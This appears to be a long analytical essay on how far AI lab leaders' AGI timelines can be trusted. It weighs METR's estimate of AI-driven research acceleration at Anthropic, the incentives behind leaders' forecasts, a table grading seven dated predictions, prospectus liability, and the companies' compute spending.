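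They then kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for a superhuman researcher in those runs was February 2027. They also tried simpler methods. A straight-line extension of recent gains in AI's "research taste" (its judgment about which ideas are worth trying) gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending staff's self-reported speed-ups gave mid-2028. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them start from data about one company. The group published quickly, warned that its modeling might contain errors, and could not say with confidence why its earlier model had failed.

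Cotra calculated that doubling a lab's overall progress would require more than doubling the speed of its researchers. A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on algorithms, which let a lab get more out of the same compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If compute used to supply a third of the growth and algorithms two-thirds, algorithms must now supply five-thirds, which is 2.5 times their old contribution. If each used to supply half, algorithms must supply three times as much. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration.

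Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where researchers' labor and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Making progress two to three times as fast would then require speeding up labor four to nine times. Cotra raised that requirement to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said AI made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. Cotra found this surprisingly close to the tenfold estimate, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

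Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds speed-ups of this size implausible. He had first written an explainer that used a sevenfold speed-up and largely endorsed METR's findings. He then worked out that such a speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its best AI models. He doubts that its researchers would agree with either statement. He also cites a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, which he translates into a speed-up of about 1.3.

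The OpenAI figure underestimates AI's total effect because it excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already provided. But OpenAI's question about giving up colleagues is better than asking people to estimate their own speed-up, because it makes them consider everything their team does. Someone who has just finished a week's work in a day may sincerely report a fivefold speed-up and forget the rest of the month, as Tadepalli admits he might. He expects the true effect to be larger than the survey implies, though not by much.

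His argument about experimental compute is stronger. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A lab whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli considers the case where experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If overall progress had doubled in speed, everything else would have to account for the remaining factor of about 1.6.

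On that assumption, experimental compute would explain about 30% of the acceleration, using the same multiplicative scale that makes an 80% share a factor of 1.7. That is more than the 20% METR leaves for all causes other than AI, but too little to make compute "roughly as important" as AI, which is how Tadepalli describes it. AI and compute would contribute equally if the acceleration were nearer 1.5, which is within METR's range. AI could still be indirectly causing the growth in experimental compute, since Tadepalli expects that growth because AI has made researchers more productive.

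He also cites Google DeepMind's return to the frontier in late 2026. If AI research assistance decided which lab leads, a lab with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, because DeepMind could have caught up for other reasons, and he concedes that its internal models may still be weaker.

Another challenge uses only public scores. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread opened in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance for that, since AI agents were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, so Anthropic's acceleration might be the same one-time gain from reasoning training, a year later. That would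 also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers. METR agrees that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025 but thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026. It could not publish its reasons, so an outsider who finds the reasoning-training explanation plausible cannot tell whether the unpublished evidence rules it out.

### When a lead of a few months helps with AGI

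Insiders see unreleased models a few weeks to six months before the public does, and knowing the training plans extends that lead by perhaps a year. Access should therefore help most with forecasts for the next six to eighteen months. Beyond that, insiders must extrapolate like everyone else. A six-month lead is about a sixth of the remaining time if AGI arrives at the end of 2029, as Hassabis's latest range allows, but about 2% if it arrives in 2050, the median year among the LEAP panel's experts.

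This argument assumes that insiders see the same progress as everyone else, only earlier, and that its pace is fixed. METR's evidence is about the pace. Suppose the LEAP experts are right that AGI is 24 years away at the old pace, and that the doubled pace lasts. The remaining 24 years become 12, and the date moves from 2050 to 2038. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 it moves to about 2045, and at the upper figure of 3 to 2034. The shift would be smaller if the experts had already allowed for some acceleration, and larger if acceleration kept growing. A reliable measurement of the pace could still change a long-range forecast by years, while early access to the next model almost never could.

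The calculation also assumes that all the remaining work gets faster. Tadepalli's first objection to the AI Futures Project is that METR measured progress toward automating AI research, while people who expect AGI to take decades mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that outperforms experts in every field. They argue that this step depends on things outside the lab, such as collecting data on other kinds of work. If such work took up half of the 24 years, doubling the speed of the rest would save only six years and move the date to 2044. The AI Futures Project doesn't treat this step as automatic either, since it expects a superhuman researcher in 2027 but gives only about even odds that AI will outperform experts in every field before 2028. But it models the step as another milestone of AI research, and METR's report offers no evidence on whether that is right.

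Insiders also cannot measure an obstacle that no model has reached. METR's finding of no obvious obstacles covered only the following year, and Anthropic redacted the details. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, said that on recent trends AI might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. The AI Futures Project now expects superhuman AI researchers within about a year. The insiders' data greatly shifted forecasts for that nearer milestone, and a lab can track its own progress toward it. Progress in law, medicine or experimental physics will be harder for a lab to track because it has fewer experts and less data in those fields.

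Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR noted that the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were increasingly saturated, meaning models solve so much of them that further gains barely show. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Insiders can partly make up for this by watching models do real work, which outsiders can do only after release. However, each insider sees mainly one lab, so Hassabis, for example, knows DeepMind's results but has to guess at Anthropic's.

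### Whether access changes beliefs

If people inside the labs expect faster progress than outsiders do, they may have learned something there, or they may have joined because they already expected it. Interviews by Field and his co-authors show the difference in outlook but can't fully separate these explanations. The team spoke to 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those interviewed disagreed about an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate, and the academics were more skeptical of it than the researchers at frontier labs.

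The sample is small and unusual. Only 14% of the 182 people the team invited agreed to take part. Seven came from literature searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion," and ten from personal networks and recommendations. People who dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion have less reason to spend an hour discussing it. Five of the nine academics were doctoral students, so the gap may partly reflect differences in seniority or field.

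The timing of the interviews suggests that selection explains the lab researchers' views better than access does. The interviews ended just before October 2025, when METR says Anthropic's acceleration began. So when the lab researchers took explosive growth more seriously than academics did, the data that later persuaded METR did not yet exist. They may have been relying on other internal results, or on everyday experience of coding with AI, which academics could also have had.

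METR's staff are better evidence that access can change people's minds. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected substantial acceleration, but after eleven weeks with Anthropic's data most of them estimated it at about twofold. They were not typical outsiders, since they had long worried about AI, but that earlier concern can't explain why they changed their estimates. A cleaner test would record researchers' expectations before they join a lab and again a year later, and compare them with those of similar researchers who stayed outside.

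Mowshowitz is impatient with people who were surprised by METR's report, because people with inside information had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up with its Opus 5.5 model, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Outsiders gave the claim little weight until an evaluator with less to gain examined the data and broadly agreed.

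## What lab leaders stand to gain or lose from the dates they give

Lab leaders have reasons both for and against giving an early date. Investors, recruits, legislators, business partners and plaintiffs' lawyers all hear the same forecast, and it pleases some of them and alarms others.

### What an early date brings in

Capital is the most valuable thing lab leaders stand to gain. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation close to $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026). In October it filed for a stock market listing that could be the biggest ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The value of such a plan depends heavily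 on when it pays off. An investor who wants a 15% annual return would pay about nineteen times as much today for a payoff in 2029 as for the same payoff in 2050.

At least one lab has put a timetable in a pitch to investors. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a private document in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That is a reason to invest at once only for someone who believes the timetable. Anthropic's revenue growth now gives investors a more ordinary reason. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Demand for its shares is therefore poor evidence that anyone is investing because of a predicted AGI date.

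An early date may also help with recruiting, since a researcher choosing between employers may prefer the one that expects to build AGI within three years, for both the work and the stock. The evidence is indirect. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Elon Musk in an email that the organization could stop sharing its science as it got closer to building AI, but that openness was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes." Musk agreed. The email is about openness, not dates, but it shows founders choosing a public position partly for its effect on recruits.

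An early date makes a leader's policy requests sound more urgent, whatever they are. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, in a submission that also asked for tighter controls on chip exports. Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, and in 2025 told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous." He thought AGI was close both times. A short timeline can be used to argue for a safety rule or a race against China, so knowing which policy a leader favors is little help in estimating how much he has skewed his date.

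### When a contract paid for AGI

OpenAI once had a direct financial reason to say that AGI had arrived. Microsoft, its main backer, held exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI was achieved, and OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

The two companies revised the agreement on October 28, 2025. OpenAI (2025) said that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI still stood to gain if the panel verified AGI, because that would end Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to confidential research methods (otherwise due to last until 2030) and the revenue-sharing agreement.

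In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the link between AGI and the payments. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive. Willison (2026) took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Two months earlier, the companies had jointly stated that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

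Brockman's statement that OpenAI had reached AGI came five months later. If the contract had driven what OpenAI's leaders said, they should have been most eager to declare AGI while doing so could still save the company money. The timing is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the models had improved a great deal by the time Brockman spoke and an earlier declaration would have started a dispute with Microsoft. An earlier declaration would also have been hard to defend, because The Information had reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to earn $100 billion in profits. But Brockman can't have been using the clause to bargain for better terms, because it no longer existed. The clause may have discouraged OpenAI's leaders from declaring AGI while it lasted, because a declaration then had consequences that it no longer has.

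### What an early date can cost

One danger of announcing AGI is that an opponent can quote the announcement in court. When Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, he asked a California court to find that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's license. His lawyers relied partly on a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers described "sparks" of AGI in the model.

The State of AI, a website about the industry, describes a similar dilemma over Anthropic's prospectus. If the company described the danger of its technology as its own staff do, plaintiffs' lawyers, short sellers and hostile senators could quote the document. If it played the danger down, Hubinger, an alignment science lead at the company, would be contradicting it publicly under his own name. Giving an early AGI date makes both problems worse because it implies that the danger is closer.

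A lab leader who convinces officials that AGI is two years away also gives them a reason to restrict his company or take it over. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalization among Anthropic's political risks, alongside its court fight with the Pentagon.

On September 12, 2026, weeks before the listing, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The appeal was less against his interest than it seems because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone. If every lab slowed together, Anthropic would keep its place among them. Warning that AI is moving too fast also suggests that one's own product is powerful.

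Embarrassment over missed dates has so far done little to restrain lab leaders. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Six days after that deadline passed, his company xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Anthropic's new stockholders will have little power to replace a leader who misses predicted dates. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, and a separate trust can elect a majority of the board.

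### Would they say "soon" whatever they believed?

The case for ignoring lab leaders almost completely starts with their incentives. Early dates help them raise money and hire people, missed dates do them almost no harm, and the definitions of AGI are loose enough to excuse most misses. A leader who privately thought AGI was thirty years away would still benefit from saying three. Listeners would hear the same date whether or not the leader believed it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

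If incentives fully explained the early dates, leaders would have started giving them when they had companies to promote, and they would write something different in private. People who left and no longer needed the company's goodwill would say that nobody inside believed the dates.

Commercial interest doesn't easily explain the dates some lab leaders give, because they held similar views before they had an AI company to promote. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published his forecast on a personal blog in December 2009, the year before the company existed. He thought 2025 was the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, and the average of his distribution was 2028. In 2025 he still gave a 50% chance within three years, according to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, so his date has hardly changed even though he has had a great deal to sell since 2009. Musk wrote in November 2014,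 a year before he helped found OpenAI, that something seriously dangerous could happen with AI within five years, or ten at most. In February 2015 Altman called it sloppy and dangerous to assume that superhuman AI was far off, though he gave no date and already ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups. Amodei is harder to test, since he was working at AI companies well before he began giving dates in public.

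The leaders also disagree. In the statements Taylor collected from 2025, Musk expected superintelligence that year or the next, Amodei expected AI better than almost everyone at almost everything in two to three years, and Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during the presidential term ending in January 2029. Hassabis said three to five years. Sutskever, who had by then raised billions for a company that intends to build only superintelligence, said AI would take five to twenty years to learn as well as a human does.

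A critic could still suspect incentives, because the leaders with less need to please investors gave later dates. Hassabis works for Google, which can pay for his research out of its other businesses, and he gave a later date than Musk, Amodei or Altman, who all depended on outside capital. Sutskever's investors had agreed to wait without a product, so a long timeline did him less harm. On this evidence, incentives could have shifted the dates by a year or two. But they can't explain differences within one company. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he put human-level AI about a decade away, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight."

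Private documents mostly suggest that lab leaders are sincere about AGI. Musk's lawsuit revealed years of emails among OpenAI's founders. In one from May 2015, Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. Altman wanted Musk's support, so this was partly a pitch. A message from September 2017 is stronger evidence, because Brockman and Sutskever risked losing Musk, their most important donor, by sending it. They told him that the corporate structure he wanted could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding them unless they committed to staying. People seldom risk their funding over who will control a technology they don't expect to exist. However, the emails are better evidence that the founders took AGI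 seriously than of when they expected it.

METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private figures also suggests that the company does not exaggerate to outsiders, since it understated its speed-up in public.

Former insiders have also had chances to expose a bluff. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he believed this would cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former staff keep their vested equity. He accused the company of recklessness, but not of inventing its timeline. Taylor quotes him as saying in 2025, "The companies seem to think strong AGI is just a few years away." Kokotajlo added that he expected it in five to ten years. Helen Toner, who had voted to remove Altman as an OpenAI board member, told senators in September 2024 that the leading companies treated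 building AGI as an entirely serious goal. Neither had any reason to protect Altman, though both have some interest in the subject, since people who warn about AGI get a bigger audience if it is close.

So most leaders probably wouldn't say "soon" if they believed otherwise. A listener may still want to discount their dates heavily, for reasons unrelated to lying.

### How sincere founders can all be early

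Suppose that in 2015 AI researchers' estimates followed a bell curve centered on 2045, with a standard deviation of 12 years, and that only those who expected AGI by 2033 thought it worth starting a company to build it. About 16% of researchers would be in that group, and their average date would be about 2027, eighteen years before the average for the field. That is close to the actual gap between the lab leaders and LEAP's experts, yet nobody in the example has lied or made an unusual mistake in reasoning. The numbers are invented, but a gap this large doesn't require an extreme cutoff.

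Investors then filter the founders again, since they have reason to prefer the one who promises a return sooner when two are equally sincere and have similar skills. Employees also choose labs whose leaders share their view of AGI timing, so a leader hears his own view repeated by his colleagues.

None of this shows that the early 16% are wrong. They may have joined the race because they understood something the rest of the field had missed.

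Money can also bias a sincere belief. The best evidence of this would come from people whose interests changed, but there is little of it. In July 2023, while Sutskever was still at OpenAI, he and a colleague wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. After leaving, he gave a range of five to twenty years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had also left, said in 2025 that AGI "just feels like a decade" away. Both men gave later dates than Altman did. Leaving may have freed them from pressure to be optimistic, or the people who expected AGI soonest may have stayed. Sutskever's two statements are also compatible, because "could arrive" within the decade is consistent with a range that starts in 2030.

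### What happened to seven dated claims

Lab leaders' missed deadlines show how large a correction their dates need, but not whether the dates came from sincere optimism or cynical salesmanship. The table gives seven claims by lab leaders and one of their companies, with the outcome as of early December 2026. For Musk's first two claims, the delay is measured to the release of GPT-6 Astra, the earliest endpoint a generous judge could choose.

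| Speaker and date | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | Missed; at least 13 months late |
| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | December 2025 | Missed; at least 8 months late |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | December 2025 | Missed at most companies; less clear in software |
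| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed in general; a month late at Anthropic by his account |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | About March 2027 | Open |
| Musk, June 2025 | Digital superintelligence in 2025 or "next year for sure" | December 2026 | Open for a few more weeks; very unlikely |
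| Altman, October 2025 | "Plausible" that OpenAI has an "intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met on time by OpenAI's definition |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the three claims due between September and December 2025 as missed. Taylor agrees about Amodei's claim and calls Musk's "mostly false," though hard to judge because AI's abilities are uneven.

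Musk's record is the easiest to interpret. Between March 2024 and June 2025 he moved his final deadline from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. That is a slip of twelve months in fifteen, close to the rate of someone who always says "next year". His definition also changed, from smarter than any single human to smarter than any human at anything. A new date from Musk therefore provides almost no information, even though he has probably believed most of the dates he has given.

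Whether Amodei's claim was right depends on whose code he meant. He didn't limit it to his own company when he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, so the natural reading is that he meant code in general, and on that reading he was wrong. That October he said the figure was already true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Taylor objects that the share of lines is the wrong measure, because a model can write nine lines in ten while a programmer still decides what to build and finds the mistakes, which may take most of the time. Amodei was nearly right about his own company and those close to it, but wrong to assume the same would hold elsewhere.

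Altman's sentence about agents deserves little credit because it contained the word "may," so strictly speaking, it could not be proved wrong. Coding agents had become common by the end of 2025, but most companies had seen no material change in output. METR later judged that, by October 2026, AI had become the main cause of faster progress at Anthropic. On that evidence, the change Altman predicted came perhaps ten months late at a company that builds the agents, and later elsewhere.

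Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI is the most important of the seven because its definition comes close to AGI. The company said such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason on its own through tasks lasting days or weeks, and interface with the physical world. Anthropic's own documents now give some reason to doubt the date. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it said the model did not seem close to replacing all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A system that equaled Nobel laureates in most fields could probably replace them, though perhaps not at competitive cost. The forecast has about four months left, and Anthropic could have a stronger model it hasn't released.

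OpenAI's research intern is the only clear success. The company announced the intern in early September 2026, defining it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes both the announcement and Altman's original statement, which gave no such definition. OpenAI was free to decide what counted as an intern and whether it had built one. But the target was only eleven months away when Altman set it, and it concerned OpenAI's own research program, where an insider's knowledge ought to help most. Altman's next target, a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, will be a harder test if OpenAI says in advance what such a researcher must be able to do.

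Seven claims are too few to establish a rate of error, and these are famous partly because they were bold. Taylor makes the same point about the wider collection, in which most evaluated predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. Taylor also reports underestimating AI in one case, when models unexpectedly solved a word puzzle. A claim that fell due in December 2025 can't yet be more than a year late, so the short delays in the lateness column don't show that leaders' dates for AGI will slip by only a few months.

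### What Anthropic told investors under threat of liability

Statements in a prospectus carry much more legal risk than statements in interviews. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. The protection US law gives many corporate forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. Regulators don't vouch for the contents of a prospectus, as stated on the cover of Anthropic's filing, so companies keep it accurate mainly because they could be sued.

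The law on opinions roughly separates insincerity from optimism. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company is not liable merely because an honest opinion in its registration statement turns out to be wrong. It can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if omitting facts about the basis for the opinion made the statement misleading. A forecast in a prospectus is therefore better evidence of what a company believes than the same forecast on a podcast.

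Anthropic's filings contain something close to such a forecast. The company rewrote its warning about the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy twice in fifteen days. On October 26 it said it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. US appeals courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already come true, which is a likely reason for the first addition. When Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met the threshold, it based this on its expectations and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

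Zinner explains how this can be consistent with Anthropic's statement a day earlier, when it released Mythos 5.2, that the model itself did not meet the threshold, a judgment the company made with some uncertainty. For the threshold to apply, the company must "observe or expect" a doubled pace, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce still greater acceleration. Expectation counts because a faster trend shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is over.

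Amodei's interviews also rest on expectation, but they go much further than Anthropic's passage on the threshold. In 2025 he said "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was quite likely in two to three years. In the passage, Anthropic committed itself to a belief about the speed of its own research but, as Zinner points out, named no future model, size for the acceleration or date. Someone could share that belief and still put AGI in the late 2030s.

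Anthropic's motives for the November 10 statement are mixed. A company faces more legal danger from leaving out a risk than from warning of one that never happens, so prospectuses tend to warn too much. METR's report had come out five days earlier, which made "may imminently meet" hard to defend. Some investors would have welcomed the news, given the plan to close the loop. But a company looking for publicity would have issued a press release, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

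The legal risk and the lack of fanfare together make it likely that Anthropic means what it wrote. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic is right, because the material it removed from METR's report included its forecasts for future models.

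## Whether the companies' spending and conduct fit their leaders' dates

When a company orders chips, hires staff and chooses which products to build, it acts on some view of the future, and it loses money if that view is wrong. Both sides of the argument over AGI dates therefore cite the companies' conduct as evidence. People who believe AGI is near argue that no one would build trillions of dollars of data centers if it were decades away. Skeptics point to advertising and shopping apps and ask why a company two years from AGI would bother with them.

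A company's spending or conduct supports its leader's stated date only if the company would have acted differently had it expected AGI much later. A lab would insure its offices against fire whether it expected AGI in 2029 or 2050, so the policy is no evidence for either date. A lab that borrowed sums it could repay only with revenue from AGI by 2030 would be taking a risk that makes no sense if it expected AGI in 2050. High spending isn't enough by itself, because companies spend heavily for many reasons unrelated to AGI.

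The test can also go wrong if the person who gives the date doesn't make the decision. Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory, for instance, but he doesn't set the budget of its parent company, Alphabet.

### Three trillion dollars of commitments

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Those plans total about $740 billion, close to the $745 billion total given in July in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026).

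The companies have committed to spending far more in later years. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's late-October count for those four companies and Oracle. Alphabet had committed to more than $1 trillion of future spending, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta to more than $800 billion. The total for the five companies included $1.3 trillion in leases that had not yet started and $1.9 trillion in orders for equipment, energy and other things.

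The best argument that this spending reflects a belief in early AGI is that it strains the companies' finances. Alphabet and Meta are among the most profitable companies in history, yet both now have negative free cash flow (they spend more on operations and investment combined than they take in). Companies that expected AI to improve slowly could have built more slowly and kept the cash.

But they would also build quickly if customers already wanted more computing power than they could supply. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that the spending would support both "our core business and emerging AI initiatives." Oracle, the first of the five to go cash-negative, expects to be positive again in 2028. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) adds that Oracle plans to spend less of its own money upfront by using supplier financing and customers' advance payments. Oracle's plan to return to positive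 cash flow within two years, partly through this outside funding, makes sense even without AGI.

TBPN Digest's *Breaking down the AI leadership landscape* (2025), a summary of a talk show, places Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, among the skeptics of AGI, even though Oracle was betting heavily on AI. The hosts were guessing at his beliefs from his public remarks. If they guessed correctly, a skeptic and a believer have made the same kind of purchase, so we can't infer from it whether a company's leader believes in AGI.

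Alphabet's commitments rose nearly eightfold in a year when the midpoint of Hassabis's range of dates for AGI hardly moved. He may have become more confident of the same date, or persuaded others at Alphabet to take it seriously, but growing demand from cloud customers is a simpler explanation.

The longest leases run for 30 years, and the only ones in Bloomberg's count that IT之家 describes as that long are Meta's. The length of a lease doesn't show whether a company expects AGI soon. Planning for rent in 2056 could mean that a company doesn't expect AGI in 2029, but a company that did expect it then might sign the same lease to get a building by 2028 and worry very little about the later rent. The yearly burden is also smaller than the headline total suggests. A bit under half of Meta's $800 billion is for leases that have not started. If Meta paid that evenly over 30 years, it would come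 to about $13 billion a year, less than a tenth of its capital spending in 2026. Some of the leases are shorter, so the true yearly figure is higher. A company paying a large premium to get the same building six months sooner would be a better sign of hurry.

The $3 trillion is a rough figure. It includes hardware products at Meta and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon, and leaves out debts and leases already in effect. The companies also report their commitments in different ways, and Microsoft's figures for orders date from the end of June.

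### Why a believer might buy too little

Cloud companies can rent spare capacity to other businesses if their own AI products disappoint. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent computing power from others to train and run their own models. If demand fell short, they would have to find other companies to take that capacity while everyone else was trying to do the same. Their orders should therefore be better evidence of their beliefs than the cloud companies' orders are, and skeptics have noted that Anthropic's look small for a company that expects AGI so soon.

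On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would probably arrive in one to three years. He called this a hunch, about 50/50, and said he was 95 or 99% sure it would happen within ten years. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, then asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying as much compute as it could.

Amodei answered that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order for 2027 long before it knew whether the growth would last. If it committed to $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt." Fivefold annual growth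 would bring in just $250 billion. Anthropic would also go bankrupt if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

He was also less sure about revenue than about the technology. He thought trillions in revenue might take another year or two after the geniuses exist, or even five. So he ordered enough computing capacity for revenue in the hundreds of billions and, as Fortune (2026) reported, accepted the risk of having too little.

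This can be rational even for someone who believes what he says about AGI, as a simplified example shows. A lab has to order its computing power for 2028 now. Amodei used a toy model in which a lab buys $100 billion of compute, uses half to train new models and half to serve customers at a high margin, and brings in $150 billion of revenue. Suppose customers will buy everything the lab can serve if AGI arrives on time, but only $150 billion worth if it arrives a year late.

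| Order for 2028 | AGI arrives on time | AGI arrives a year late |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 billion profit | $50 billion profit |
| $400 billion | $200 billion profit | $250 billion loss and bankruptcy |

If the lab cares only about that year's profit, the large order is the better choice once the lab is more than 67% sure that AGI will arrive on time. But bankruptcy would also cost it all its later profits, and if those are worth $500 billion, the threshold rises to 84%. A leader who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving on time and one who gave it 80% would then both place the small order.

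Anthropic's cautious order therefore doesn't show that Amodei disbelieves his dates, but it doesn't support him either, because the same order would suit a leader who expected AGI in 2045. An outsider could learn much only from a very large order, and a reckless leader might place one without any particular belief about when AGI will arrive. Amodei said he had the impression that some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet."

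Cloud companies spend the most, but they need the least confidence in early AGI to justify it because they can rent out unused capacity. If a company could rent that capacity out for 80% of what it cost, the large order would lose only $10 billion if AGI came late, and the company should place it if it is more than about 29% sure that AGI will come early. If a glut pushed the rent down to half of cost, the company would need to be 50% sure.

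The first of Patel's two good replies to Amodei was that real geniuses in a data center wouldn't have to wait for customers, because they could start their own companies or do AI research. This weakens Amodei's point about slow revenue, but not his point about the risk of being wrong by a year, because a lab has to pay for its data centers before the geniuses arrive.

The second reply was that a competitor might buy the trillion dollars of compute. The example can include a rival that places the large order and, if AGI comes on time, takes half the later profits of a lab with the small order. The large order then becomes the better choice at 67% instead of 84%. A believer should therefore buy more if he expects the race to have a single winner. On the podcast, Amodei expected three or perhaps four companies to share the market, as in cloud computing. His cautious orders fit that view much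 better than they fit Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors, which predicted that the leaders would pull too far ahead to catch.

Patel said that Amodei's caution seemed to fit someone who thought AI was ten years from earning trillions of dollars. Amodei rejected this and made a checkable prediction. He found it hard to see how the industry's revenue would not reach the trillions before 2030.

Anthropic's results since then suggest that it did buy too little. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $68 billion, nearly seven times the rate in January. Rijo's report on those results linked the company's operating loss to $5 billion of short-term compute. A company that had ordered cautiously and then grown quickly would need to buy capacity at short notice, whether it had been cautious because it doubted AGI or only because it feared bankruptcy.

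Industry-wide spending will provide a clearer test. Amodei estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and tripling that each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. The five companies in Bloomberg's count have committed about that much in total, over periods of up to 30 years. They could still match his projection, since buyers usually order only a year or two ahead, but orders for 2029 would have to grow several times over by the end of 2027.

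### Research and serving customers

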